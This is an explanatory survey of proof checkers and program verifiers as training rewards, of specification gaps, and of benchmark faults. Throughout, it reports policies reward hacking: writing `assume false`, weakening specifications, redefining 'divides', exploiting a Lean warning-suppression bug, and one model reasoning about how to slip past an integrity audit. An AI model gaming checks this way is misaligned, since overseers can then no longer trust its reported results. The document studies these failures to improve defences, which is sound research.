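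Lean's elaboration shows whether a proof is accepted and, if not, which tactic failed first. Kim and Yun turn this into a reward for each tactic. In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. They reduce each score by the share of the group's proofs that Lean accepted, then add the result to the usual GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token.

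Suppose Lean accepts two proofs out of eight. Each rejected proof has an ordinary advantage of about −0.58. A sound tactic in a rejected proof gets −0.58 − 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.88, and a tactic after the first error gets −0.93, so the method barely separates them. The method matters more when all eight proofs fail, because the ordinary advantage is then zero, but sound tactics still get −0.05 and tactics after the first error get −0.1. Since sound tactics in a failed proof never score above zero, a policy should gain little by adding true but useless steps to failed proofs.

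Kim and Yun applied this to a model that Dong and Ma had trained. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition-level problems, the model solved 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem, up from 56.7%. Training on the final verdict alone gained about half as much, and training on the steps alone gained almost nothing. On ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics, the step rewards helped with 32 attempts but not with 64. These gains are small, and Ji and colleagues had no success with their own structured reward. One likely reason is that a valid tactic may not help complete the proof. Ji and colleagues got better results by letting the model revise its proof using Lean's error messages, which added 2.0 to 3.2 points on MiniF2F.

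### What a program verifier checks

In Lean, the policy has to supply tactics for the whole proof. Program verifiers such as Dafny find most of the proof automatically and need only hints. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a method called `Find`, which looks for the number `x` in an array `a`. The comments here are new:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  // SPECIFICATION: i is a position, or the array's length
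  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length
  // if i is a position, x is there
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x
  // x is nowhere before i
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x
{
  i := 0;                          // IMPLEMENTATION
  while i < a.Length
    // PROOF ANNOTATIONS: true before and after every pass
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    // no x found so far
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x
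  {
    if a[i] == x { return; }       // found it
    i := i + 1;                    // otherwise move on
  }
}
```

The specification consists of three *postconditions*, marked `ensures`. Together they allow exactly one answer for each input, which is the position of the first `x`, or the array's length if there is no `x`. A specification can also have *preconditions*, which limit the inputs the method must handle. The two *loop invariants* are proof annotations and have no effect when the program runs.

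Dafny does not run the method. It derives a list of *proof obligations*, logical claims that must all hold if the program is to meet its specification:

- The invariants hold on entry, when `i` is 0 and there are no earlier positions to check.
- Each pass through the loop preserves them. If `x` was not before position `i`, and is not at `i` either, then it is not before position `i + 1`.
- The postconditions hold on both ways out. If the method returns early, `x` is at position `i`. If the loop finishes, `i` equals the array's length, and the second invariant rules out an `x` anywhere.
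- The program never reads outside the array, and the loop eventually stops.

Dafny passes these claims to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them all, then `Find` is correct for every array of every length.

If someone deletes the second invariant, `Find` still works, but Dafny can no longer prove the third postcondition and rejects the program. Verifiers of this kind are sound but not *complete*, which means they reject some correct programs. Training with GRPO would make the model less likely to write those programs, so in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned only on programs that the verifier accepted.

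Wilf and colleagues applied self-play to programming using Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One model wrote specifications at a requested difficulty, and a solver with 3 billion parameters wrote programs and proofs to meet them. On 274 problems translated from Dafny, the solver's success rate on a single attempt was 34.5% after expert iteration on the original specifications alone and 65.6% when the first model also proposed new ones. When the researchers trained on those problems and tested on 78 others, the rates were 11.0% and 25.3%.

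### A reward built from proof obligations

Ma and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In *annotation repair*, the model receives a correct program without its proof annotations and must restore them. In *code generation*, it receives only the specification and writes both the program and the annotations. It has up to 20 turns, in which it can run the verifier, read the errors and try again.

A policy with this much freedom could get `Find` past the verifier without searching for anything, even with Dafny working as designed. It could delete the third postcondition and always return the array's length. It could add a precondition that the array is empty and return 0. Or it could write `assume false`, which tells Dafny to accept a contradiction, from which anything follows.

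The reward therefore combines a measure of progress with penalties for such shortcuts. Dafny's errors fall into categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination. Before the episode starts, the training system counts the obligations $N_c$ that the task requires in each category $c$. If a submission leaves $e_c$ of them unproved, its *obligation ratio* is

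$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

where the sums cover only the categories that the task involves. In code generation the weight $w_c$ is 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety, and 0.25 for the rest. The score then starts from $\Omega$, adds 2 for a complete and honest proof, and subtracts 1 if the policy has altered the specification and 3 if it has assumed something it should have proved.

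| Submission | Example for `Find` | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, honest proof | The program above | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | The second invariant is missing | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies with an altered specification | The third postcondition is missing | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | `assume false` | −2 or lower |

If only the three postconditions of `Find` count toward the score and one remains unproved, the score is 0.67, compared with 3 for the finished proof. There is a penalty for submitting nothing because most early attempts score close to zero, and without the penalty the policy submitted less and less often.

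For annotation repair, the training system also gives partial credit by testing whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove annotations from a reference proof that the model hasn't seen. It inserts each hidden annotation as a separate claim. An earlier design inserted them as extra loop invariants, but a verifier may assume a loop's invariants while checking that the loop preserves them, so the hidden annotations helped to prove themselves. As a result, even programs with meaningless annotations passed most of these tests.

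Partial credit is a proxy even when the verifier is sound, and it fails in one of the published episodes. The task was to find two numbers in an unsorted array with a given sum. The model first submitted a method that works only on sorted arrays, yet its obligation ratio was a perfect 1. Dafny had reported errors only in loop invariants that the model had added itself, and those don't count in code generation. The model's final program was correct but lacked some annotations, and it scored 0.67 on its own. Programs with complete proofs still score highest because they earn a bonus, but among the unfinished attempts, the score ranked a wrong program above a correct one.

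Ma and colleagues also tried a different training algorithm, which uses a second network to predict the score. The training reward rose while the share of held-out programs that passed verification fell. They attribute this to the second network learning to predict the large penalties and neglecting the finer differences between honest attempts. With GRPO, which doesn't need such a network, the reward and the verified rate rose together.

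### The integrity audit

The system runs an *integrity audit* on every submission to decide when the penalties apply, and the audit's result can override the verifier's. One part of the audit extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it, clause by clause, with the original. Changes to layout or comments pass, but an added precondition or a weaker postcondition fails. The other part searches the program for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as assumptions, axioms and admitted lemmas.

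Comparing specifications is the stronger check because the system has the correct answer to compare against. The search for forbidden constructs is, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, only as good as the list it uses.

In one episode the specification was impossible to meet. It asked for a whole number whose square lies strictly between two given numbers, but no such number exists for 4 and 8. The model noted this in its reasoning, then wrote `assume false`. Dafny reported success on every obligation, so a reward based on the verifier alone would have given the full 3 points. With the audit, the score was −3. On the next turn, the model ran out of space while reasoning about whether a differently worded `assume` would get past the audit.

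Early in training, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, the share fell to near zero on Dafny programs. This is good evidence that the penalties changed the policy's behaviour. But the audit only counted shortcuts on its list, so the policy may have used others.

### Results with the verifier as reward

Ma and colleagues tested the 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. They compared their reward with a binary reward, which gave 1 for a complete proof that passed the audit and 0 for everything else. They also compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated the reference solutions. The table gives the share of held-out programs that passed both the verifier and the audit.

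| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Obligation-based reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The two rewards worked about equally well on annotation repair but differed by more than 22 points on code generation. Both used the same verifier and audit, so the lower score came from sparse rewards rather than weak checking. Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse, perhaps because a finished proof doesn't show how to recover from a failed one.

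The code-generation test had only 124 programs, and the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using those same programs. This inflates the scores of every trained model in the table, but probably not by enough to explain a 22-point gap.

Part of the gain came from a separate model that Ma and colleagues trained to repair annotations. They froze this helper and had it rewrite the annotations of each submission during code generation. The policy received the better of the scores for the original and rewritten versions, so bad suggestions did not lower its reward. Without the helper, the result was 88.7%. The policy trained on Dafny also improved at generating Rust code with Verus, from 17.2% to 36.6%, although its training had included neither. Smaller models gained less, with the 14-billion-parameter model going from 41.8% to 50.0%.

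### From proofs to repository patches

DafnyBench programs are mostly short, with a median specification of 16 lines. For something closer to ordinary software work, Ma and colleagues used SWE-Proof, which pairs each of 500 reported issues from real Python projects with a specification of the behaviour a fix requires. The specifications are written for Nagini, a Python verifier. After training, the largest model wrote and proved a program for all 109 held-out issues, up from 56.3% before.

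But these programs are separate models of the required behaviour, and proving one does not change the project's code. In a further experiment, the model therefore had to submit both a verified Nagini program and a patch to the project for each issue. The project's own tests, which the model could not see, graded the patch. On held-out issues, the share resolved by the patches rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share with a verified program rose from 76.1% to 88.1%.

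The experiment can't show that learning to prove the behaviour taught the model to fix the code, because the reward also included a score for passing the hidden tests, so the model was learning to write patches directly. Without the annotation helper, the share of resolved issues showed no clear upward trend. A proof also didn't guarantee a working patch. At the last evaluation, 87.2% of issues had a verified program and 72.5% had a patch that passed, so at least 16 of the 109 issues had a verified program but a failing patch.

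### The Gödel machine

In all these loops, proofs determine which answers earn a reward, but an ordinary training algorithm then updates the policy without proving that the update improves it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a stricter design in which a program may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with some method for solving problems and a *proof searcher*. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and a *utility function* that defines success. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

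$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, $T$ the end of the machine's life, and $\mu$ the probability distribution of the environment's responses. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When the searcher finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which may replace any part of the old one, including the searcher.

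A program that leaves its code as it is can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now has higher utility than leaving the code alone therefore also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite with such a proof globally optimal, given the utility function and the axioms.

The drawback of strict checking is most severe in the Gödel machine, which has to pass up every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. Developers normally find out whether a change to a complex program helps by testing it, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later coding agent, uses tests instead of proofs.

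The designers still choose the utility function. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The machine can prove that a rewrite will raise this total, but the proof cannot show that the bits record what the designers wanted.

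## When the specification does not say what was meant

Proof assistants and program verifiers share the Gödel machine's limit, because a proof cannot show that its target is what the designers wanted. Write $\varphi_{\text{given}}$ for the specification that the checker receives and $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$ for the condition that the designers have in mind. If a sound checker accepts a program $a$, then

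$$a \models \varphi_{\text{given}}$$

which means that $a$ satisfies the given specification. As Tan (2026) points out in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, this does not imply that the given specification matches the intended one.

Acceptance guarantees success at the intended task only if every program that satisfies $\varphi_{\text{given}}$ also satisfies $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$. "The output is ordered" does not meet this condition, because the empty-list program satisfies it without sorting anything. A specification can also be too strict. If it required a sorting function to leave the original list unchanged, the checker would reject correct functions that sort a list in place.

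### Why no proof can close the gap

A proof can only connect one formal statement to another, but what people want from a program begins as an idea or a paragraph of English. At some point a person has to read a formula and judge whether it captures the idea. If designers doubt their specification, they can write a second formal statement of what they want and prove that the first implies it, but then they have to ask whether the second is right. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made this argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They thought it self-evident but found that it was controversial.

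They also argued that a proof that a program meets its specification is worth something only if people developed the two independently. If programmers keep adjusting the specification until the program passes, they no longer have a separate standard to check it against. This objection is stronger now that one language model can write the program, the specification and the proof. If the model misreads the task, it can put the same mistake into both the program and the specification, and a sound checker will accept the result.

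The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different problem in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish what an algorithm does mathematically, but only observation can show how the physical machine running it behaves. A proof that a function sorts every list assumes that the processor and memory follow the rules of the programming language. If the memory is faulty, the output may be wrong even though the proof is valid.

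The usual reply to De Millo and colleagues is that a specification is often much shorter than the program, so people can inspect it. For a sorting function, "the output is ordered and is a permutation of the input" fits on one line however the function works. A reader who would miss a bug in forty lines of code has a fair chance of noticing that the word "permutation" is missing. De Millo and colleagues accepted that specifications of algorithms are concise, but argued that the specification of a working system can be as long as the program and may change every day. Their extreme case was the payroll of the French national railway, which used more than 3,000 pay rates, all of which a specification would have to list.

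So the reply works for tasks that are easier to state than to carry out, such as sorting, and fails where most of the difficulty lies in deciding what the program should do. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* later that year. He wrote that it made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions about verification, which seems fair. De Millo and colleagues wrongly predicted that no verifier would ever accept a real-life program, and researchers have since verified compilers and operating-system kernels. Their argument about specifications has held up better. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck.

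### Wrong statements in formal mathematics

Competition and textbook problems should be an easy case, since mathematicians mostly agree on what each one means. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used collections of such problems in Lean, along with the modified copies (forks) that other researchers had released. The 13 versions contain 10,318 problems, many of them repeated across versions.

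Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. Most were warnings about a risky pattern, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero, and some were false alarms. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark, ProverBench, by hand and judged 42 of them to be real problems. A further distinction matters more: 398 of the findings came with a certificate that a machine can check, for example a counterexample that shows a supposed theorem to be false. About half of these 398 seem to come from a single habit in ProverBench, whose files assert facts as axioms instead of leaving them to be proved. Because the versions overlap, none of these figures is an error rate. But they do show that wrong statements are common enough to affect results. (The audit also records ways for invalid proofs to pass, which is a separate problem from a wrong statement.)

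One faulty statement leaves out a hypothesis. The exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a "normal Sylow $p$-subgroup" for some prime $p$ that divides 312. A *group* is a set with an operation that can always be undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A Sylow $p$-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of $p$, and "normal" is a symmetry condition that it meets whenever it is the only one for its $p$.

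The real proof uses $312 = 24 \times 13$. By a standard theorem, the number of subgroups with 13 elements must divide 24 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. Only 1 does both, so there is one such subgroup, and it is normal. The Lean version called for some number $p$ but did not require it to be prime or to divide 312, so a prover can choose $p = 1$. Every power of 1 is 1, so the subgroup has a single element, and a one-element subgroup is always normal. Requiring $p$ to be prime would not fix the statement. Since 5 does not divide 312, the largest subgroup whose size is a power of 5 also has one element, so $p = 5$ works too.

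Another benchmark, CombiBench, contained a *vacuous* theorem, one whose hypotheses nothing can satisfy. The problem was about an infinite word in the letters a and b with minimal period $N$. This means that shifting the word by $N$ places leaves it unchanged and that no smaller shift does. In Lean, the second condition read:

$$\text{for all } N' < N,\ \ N' \text{ is not a period of the word}$$

But $N'$ can be 0, and shifting a word by 0 places always leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. A model-written proof derived the contradiction in a few lines without addressing the question about words, and Lean correctly accepted it. Requiring $0 < N' < N$ removes the contradiction, and the benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

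The third example comes from the way Lean handles subtraction. Every function in Lean has to return a value of its declared type. The natural numbers have no negatives, so $2 - 3$ in the natural numbers is 0. A problem in the FormalMath benchmark defines $M$ as the numbers of the form $a^2 + 1$ and $N$ as the numbers of the form $b^2 - 4b + 5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers, and claims that $N$ contains all of $M$ and something more. The translation used natural numbers throughout:

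| $b$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b^2 - 4b + 5$ in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| The same expression in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

The set $M$ is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, $N$ contains all of these and also 1, so the claim is true. In Lean, $N$ starts at 5 and lacks 2, so the claim is false and no sound checker will accept a proof of it.

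Errors like these raise some benchmark scores and lower others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements of 20 problems that had certified faults and that two provers had both failed to solve. One prover then solved three and the other solved two. Pass rates fell on a corrected version of the ProofNet benchmark, whose original statements were often too weak.

In training, an unprovable statement only wastes computation, because every attempt scores 0. A statement that is too weak or vacuous does more harm because it lets a shortcut earn the full reward. A policy trained on enough of these statements could learn to look for contradictory hypotheses before it tries any mathematics.

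Language models can help find faulty statements, though they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems chosen because their errors were already known, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87%, and 30% of its alarms were correct. A person who knows the mathematics still has to read what the models flag.

### An open problem solved in the wrong form

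In late 2025 a statement of this kind led to an apparent solution of an open problem. Mathematicians have been translating Paul Erdős's unsolved questions into Lean, and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system built by the company Harmonic, proved the formal version of Problem 124 on its own. The proof was valid, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

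The problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Aristotle proved a version that lets the sum include 1, the zeroth power of each base. This proof did not settle the harder version, which excludes 1. Erdős's own wording is ambiguous on this point, so it is hard to blame only the translation. The case is closer to the one De Millo and colleagues described, in which people must decide what an informal question means before anyone can formalise it.

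People found the mistake because an easy answer to a famous problem attracts attention. But during training, a policy may produce thousands of accepted proofs an hour, and an easy proof of an obscure exercise looks like progress.

### Training on weak program specifications

Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs, using a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. The 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming problems that other researchers had translated into Dafny. A program received a reward of 1 if it compiled and passed the verifier, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also received 0 if it changed the preconditions or postconditions, or used a known bypass such as `assume false`. Ma and colleagues used their integrity audit to guard against the same tricks.

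The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. Given the partial credit for compiling, Dafny must have accepted between 53% and 58% of the programs at that step. By step 500, the end of the run, the training reward had risen to 0.752, but the validation reward had fallen to 0.539.

Tan then read some of the accepted programs. This one is for a task called Cowbell Packing (the comments are new):

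```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>)  // n cowbells, k boxes
    returns (result: int)                  // L lists the sizes
  requires ValidInput(n, k, L)
  ensures result >= 0                      // the whole postcondition
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The original contest problem is to find the smallest box size that lets $k$ equal boxes hold all the cowbells, with at most two in each box. For cowbells of sizes 2 and 5 and a single box, the answer is 7. This program returns 0 for every input. Dafny accepts it because the postcondition only requires a non-negative result.

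A faithful specification would require both that the cowbells fit into boxes of the returned size and that they do not fit into boxes of any smaller size. A program could satisfy the first condition alone by returning the sum of all the sizes, and the second alone by continuing to return 0.

In another task, the postcondition required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function that appeared in the prompt with its formula, $ab - a - b + 1$. The policy's program called the helper. Tan treats this as specification hacking too, but unlike the cowbell program, this one returns the correct answer. That is fine if the designers only want a function that returns the right area, but if they want the policy to learn to work out such formulas, the task teaches it very little.

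Weakly specified tasks can dominate training even if they are a minority, because GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results. If a policy passes a task with probability $p$ and makes $K$ attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

In groups of eight attempts, a weakly specified task that the policy passes 10% of the time produces both passes and failures in 57% of groups, compared with only 0.8% for a faithfully specified task that it passes 0.1% of the time. Until the policy has mastered the weakly specified tasks, most of what it learns can come from them.

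The training system logged only five validation prompts at each checkpoint, so the thesis can show that the policy exploited weak specifications but not how often. A later step gives a rough idea of the scale. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark for faithfulness to the original problem, leaked solutions and difficulty. Only 196 of the 677 tasks derived from APPS passed this filter, compared with 294 of the 443 from DafnyBench. The filter also removed tasks that were too easy, and the judge model will have made mistakes, so the 71% of APPS tasks it rejected is not an estimate of the share with faulty specifications.

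When Tan repeated the training on the filtered tasks, the validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell back to 0.097. The new tasks were harder and came from more sources, so the difference from the earlier 0.581 does not measure how much of the first result was spurious. With better specifications, the policy also had fewer early successes to learn from. A larger model with 30 billion parameters, allowed up to four attempts at each task, did better when it could read Dafny's error messages between attempts. Training raised the share of filtered validation tasks it solved from 5.4% to 31.1%.

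### What a hack rate counts

Tan proposes a measure of cheating called the *hack rate*. A program is a *raw pass* if Dafny accepts it. It is a *strict success* if it also leaves the specification unchanged and contains no forbidden construct. The hack rate is the share of raw passes that are not strict successes:

$$\text{hack rate} = \Pr[\text{not a strict success} \mid \text{raw pass}]$$

If Dafny accepts 100 programs, of which 12 weaken a postcondition and 3 others use `assume false`, the hack rate is 15%.

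By this definition, the cowbell program is a strict success because it leaves the specification unchanged and contains nothing forbidden. A policy could therefore have a hack rate of zero even if every program it wrote was useless. Developers can use the hack rate to detect tampering with the given specification, but measuring the specification gap requires a separate standard, such as tests for the original problem or a person who reads the program with that problem in mind.

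### A verified compressor with an unverified parser

In the APPS tasks, the specification was too weak for the function it described. Larger programs can also fail because some part of them has no specification at all. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the widely used zlib compression software, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems covers all data smaller than a gigabyte:

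$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(\text{data})) = \text{data}$$

This is a good example of a short specification that a person can read and understand, but it is weaker than it looks. By itself, the theorem would hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so a policy rewarded only for satisfying it would have no reason to compress anything. The proofs for lean-zip also cover the compression method, so lean-zip does not have this flaw. The theorem also does not cover decompressing a file that `compress` did not produce, which is what an attacker would send.

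*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip. A programmer removed the theorems and documentation from the code, so that a Claude agent would not learn that the program was verified and give up, then had the agent attack the remaining code. The agent ran the program about 105 million times on generated and damaged files. It found no memory errors in the verified code, a strong result for software of this kind.

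It did find a 156-byte ZIP file that crashed the program. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and the size recorded in this one was several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP files tried to allocate that much memory without checking the recorded size against the actual length of the file, and ran out. The ordinary `unzip` program makes that check first.

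Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP files. The post compares this to CompCert, a verified C compiler in which Yang and colleagues found bugs in 2011 only outside the verified parts. The missing requirement in lean-zip is that the program should never request more memory than the length of the file can justify. This is easy to state once someone has thought of it, and the agents could probably have proved it. A stronger prover would not have helped, because nobody had specified the requirement.

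### What the proofs about 123 libraries cover

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much bigger project, in which Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years, and sometimes fixed them before writing the proof.

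A typical proof shows that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, such as reading beyond the end of an array, on any input up to a set size. The proof applies to the program when it is compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and runs on a single thread.

Each limit leaves some cases unproven. Another application may call the library's functions in an order that the test program never uses, run several threads at once, or accept larger inputs. The property also concerns crashes, not whether the output is correct. An image library that returned a black square for every picture would still be memory-safe. If developers used this property as the only reward, a policy could satisfy it by replacing each library with code that rejects every file.

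The narrowness of the property also makes the project possible at this scale. "No memory errors" means the same thing for an image library as for an audio library, so people can define it once and apply it 123 times. A proof that the image library decodes pictures correctly would need a specification of the image format, and the next library would need a different one. Because the property is so narrow, the project is hard to compare with earlier verification work. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, but it covered what the kernel does as well as whether it crashes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the seL4 team also had to revise the specification many times to match the behaviour they intended.

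Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean very different things by "formally verified." The phrase applies equally to the cowbell program, lean-zip and seL4. It is informative only when accompanied by a statement of which property was proved.

### Specifying safety itself

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a way to prove that an AI system is safe. Developers would build three things. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of an unacceptable outcome, so the world model does not have to predict everything exactly.

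An insulin pump gives a simple illustration. Suppose the world model assumes that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by between 1.5 and 2.5 points, and the safety specification requires that no dose take blood sugar below 4. When blood sugar $g$ is above 6, the controller gives a dose of

$$d = \frac{g - 6}{2.5}$$

and otherwise it gives none. According to the model, a dose can lower blood sugar by at most $2.5d = g - 6$. Blood sugar therefore never falls below 6 because of a dose, and the controller meets the specification with room to spare.

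Now suppose the patient exercises, which makes each unit of insulin lower blood sugar by 5 points instead. At a reading of 11, the controller gives 2 units, and blood sugar falls to 1, which is dangerously low. The proof is still correct, but its world model did not include exercise. This is Fetzer's objection applied to a patient instead of a processor. Only observing patients can show whether the assumed range is right.

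The designers can widen the range to allow for exercise, but the pump would then give smaller doses and leave blood sugar too high at other times. They can also make the pump raise an alarm when a dose has more effect than the model allows. These sensible precautions may be enough for a device with one main effect on one measurable quantity. But a general-purpose assistant affects the world mostly through what people do after reading its answers. A world model for it would have to predict how people react to advice, and nobody has a model of human behaviour that could support a proof of this kind. If the model allowed for every possible reaction, only a system that never replied would pass, because some reader might misuse almost any answer.

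Even with a perfect world model, the designers would have to define harm. A natural definition is that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but "otherwise" needs a point of comparison. If an assistant connected to a home's sensors detects a gas leak and does not mention it, the residents are no worse off than they would be without an assistant, so its silence counts as harmless. Compared with the best action available, silence is harmful, but so is nearly everything else the assistant does, since few actions are the best possible. The designers must also decide how to treat an action that helps many people and hurts a few, such as giving a vaccine with rare side effects.

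People disagree about these questions, and writing one answer in formal notation does not settle them. For the pump, doctors can agree that blood sugar below 4 is too low, and the specification can leave out the rest of medicine. A specification of harm in general would have to include an answer to every disputed question, and a verifier would enforce a bad answer as strictly as a good one.

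## When a proof checker accepts an invalid proof

Even if a formal statement means exactly what the designers intended, a policy may collect the reward without proving it. Several programs process the policy's text before it receives a reward, and any of them can have a bug. These programs and the axioms that a proof may use make up the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for an acceptance to be reliable.

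Lean's front end translates the policy's text into proof terms and reports errors. The kernel checks those terms, and a compiler runs calculations that some proofs rely on. Outside Lean, a script in the training system submits the text, reads Lean's output and determines whether the proof passes. During training, policies have mostly bypassed the kernel by exploiting the script or the front end.

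### Editing the text around a theorem

The Chinese company Meituan trained *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, a model with 560 billion parameters, using Lean as the proof checker. The checking script tested whether each submission compiled and whether its theorem still matched the one in the prompt. The model could add anything else to the file, since legitimate proofs often need their own imports, definitions and lemmas.

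Around step 80, the pass rate on the training problems surged. The researchers found that the policy was cheating by changing the text around the theorem. They sorted the cheats into nine kinds and illustrated them with a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. In that problem, $S$ is a non-empty set of positive whole numbers such that, whenever $n$ is in $S$, so is every positive divisor of $2025^n - 15^n$. The task is to prove that $S$ contains every positive whole number.

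One kind of cheat keeps the theorem's wording but changes its meaning by redefining "divides" earlier in the file, so that every number divides every other. Every positive number is then a divisor of $2025^n - 15^n$ and belongs to $S$, and the proof takes a few lines. Other kinds assume something false or make Lean stop processing the file before it reaches the theorem. Most of these cheats don't require a flaw in the kernel. For example, if a file assumes a contradiction, the theorem does follow from the file's assumptions.

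The researchers then wrote a stricter check, which parses each submission and compares its structure with the original problem. They added this check to the reward, went back to step 80 and resumed training. Finally, they had the cheating policy and the retrained one each attempt 1,024 training problems.

| Checks passed | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
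| Compiles and has the right theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Passes the stricter check as well | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The cheating policy scored much higher than the retrained policy under the old reward, but the retrained policy proved 74% more problems under the stricter check. By that check, 713 of the 999 proofs that the old reward accepted were invalid. This was large-scale reward hacking even though a formal checker scored the proofs, and it became dominant within about 20 steps. Checking that the theorem was unchanged caught only 4 of the 1,003 submissions that compiled.

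The figure of 286 probably understates what the cheating policy could prove, because once cheating earned reward, training gave the policy no incentive to attempt an honest proof, even of an easy problem. We also can't tell from the comparison whether honest proofs became rarer after step 80 or just didn't become more common.

Even after the repair, 203 of the 702 submissions with the right theorem failed the stricter check. Either the policy was still using cheats it had learned by step 80, or the check rejects some valid proofs. The check also looks for known kinds of cheating, so it can miss new ones, as can the list of forbidden constructs in Ma and colleagues' integrity audit.

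### Success messages without a proof

A script can also accept an invalid proof if it relies on what Lean's front end reports. The best-known case involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model, and `apply?`, a command people use while writing a proof to search Lean's library for useful lemmas. The command leaves a gap in the proof, which Lean represents with a placeholder called `sorry`. Lean normally warns about any theorem that contains `sorry`.

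Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced three of the model's invalid proofs to a few lines that seemed to prove a falsehood in Lean 4.9.0 with no error or warning. Two behaviours combined to cause this. `apply?` marked the gap it left in the proof as already reported, although Lean had not reported it. Lean suppresses error messages that involve a gap marked this way, to avoid reporting one mistake twice, and this hid an unrelated error in the proof. That error still stopped Lean from recording the theorem, so the kernel never checked it. A script that treated the lack of error messages as success therefore counted the theorem as proved.

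Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, told Zhu that this was a user interface bug and did not make Lean unsound, because no later proof could use the missing theorem. That is a fair description of Lean, but a training loop would still reward the model as soon as the script counted a pass. The tool lean4checker, which rechecks recorded theorems, did not detect the problem because there was no theorem to recheck. A program for grading students' homework did detect it, because it looked for the theorem by name and could not find it. Lean 4.13 fixed the version of the bug that the model had used, and Lean 4.20 fixed a related bug that Zhu found while investigating.

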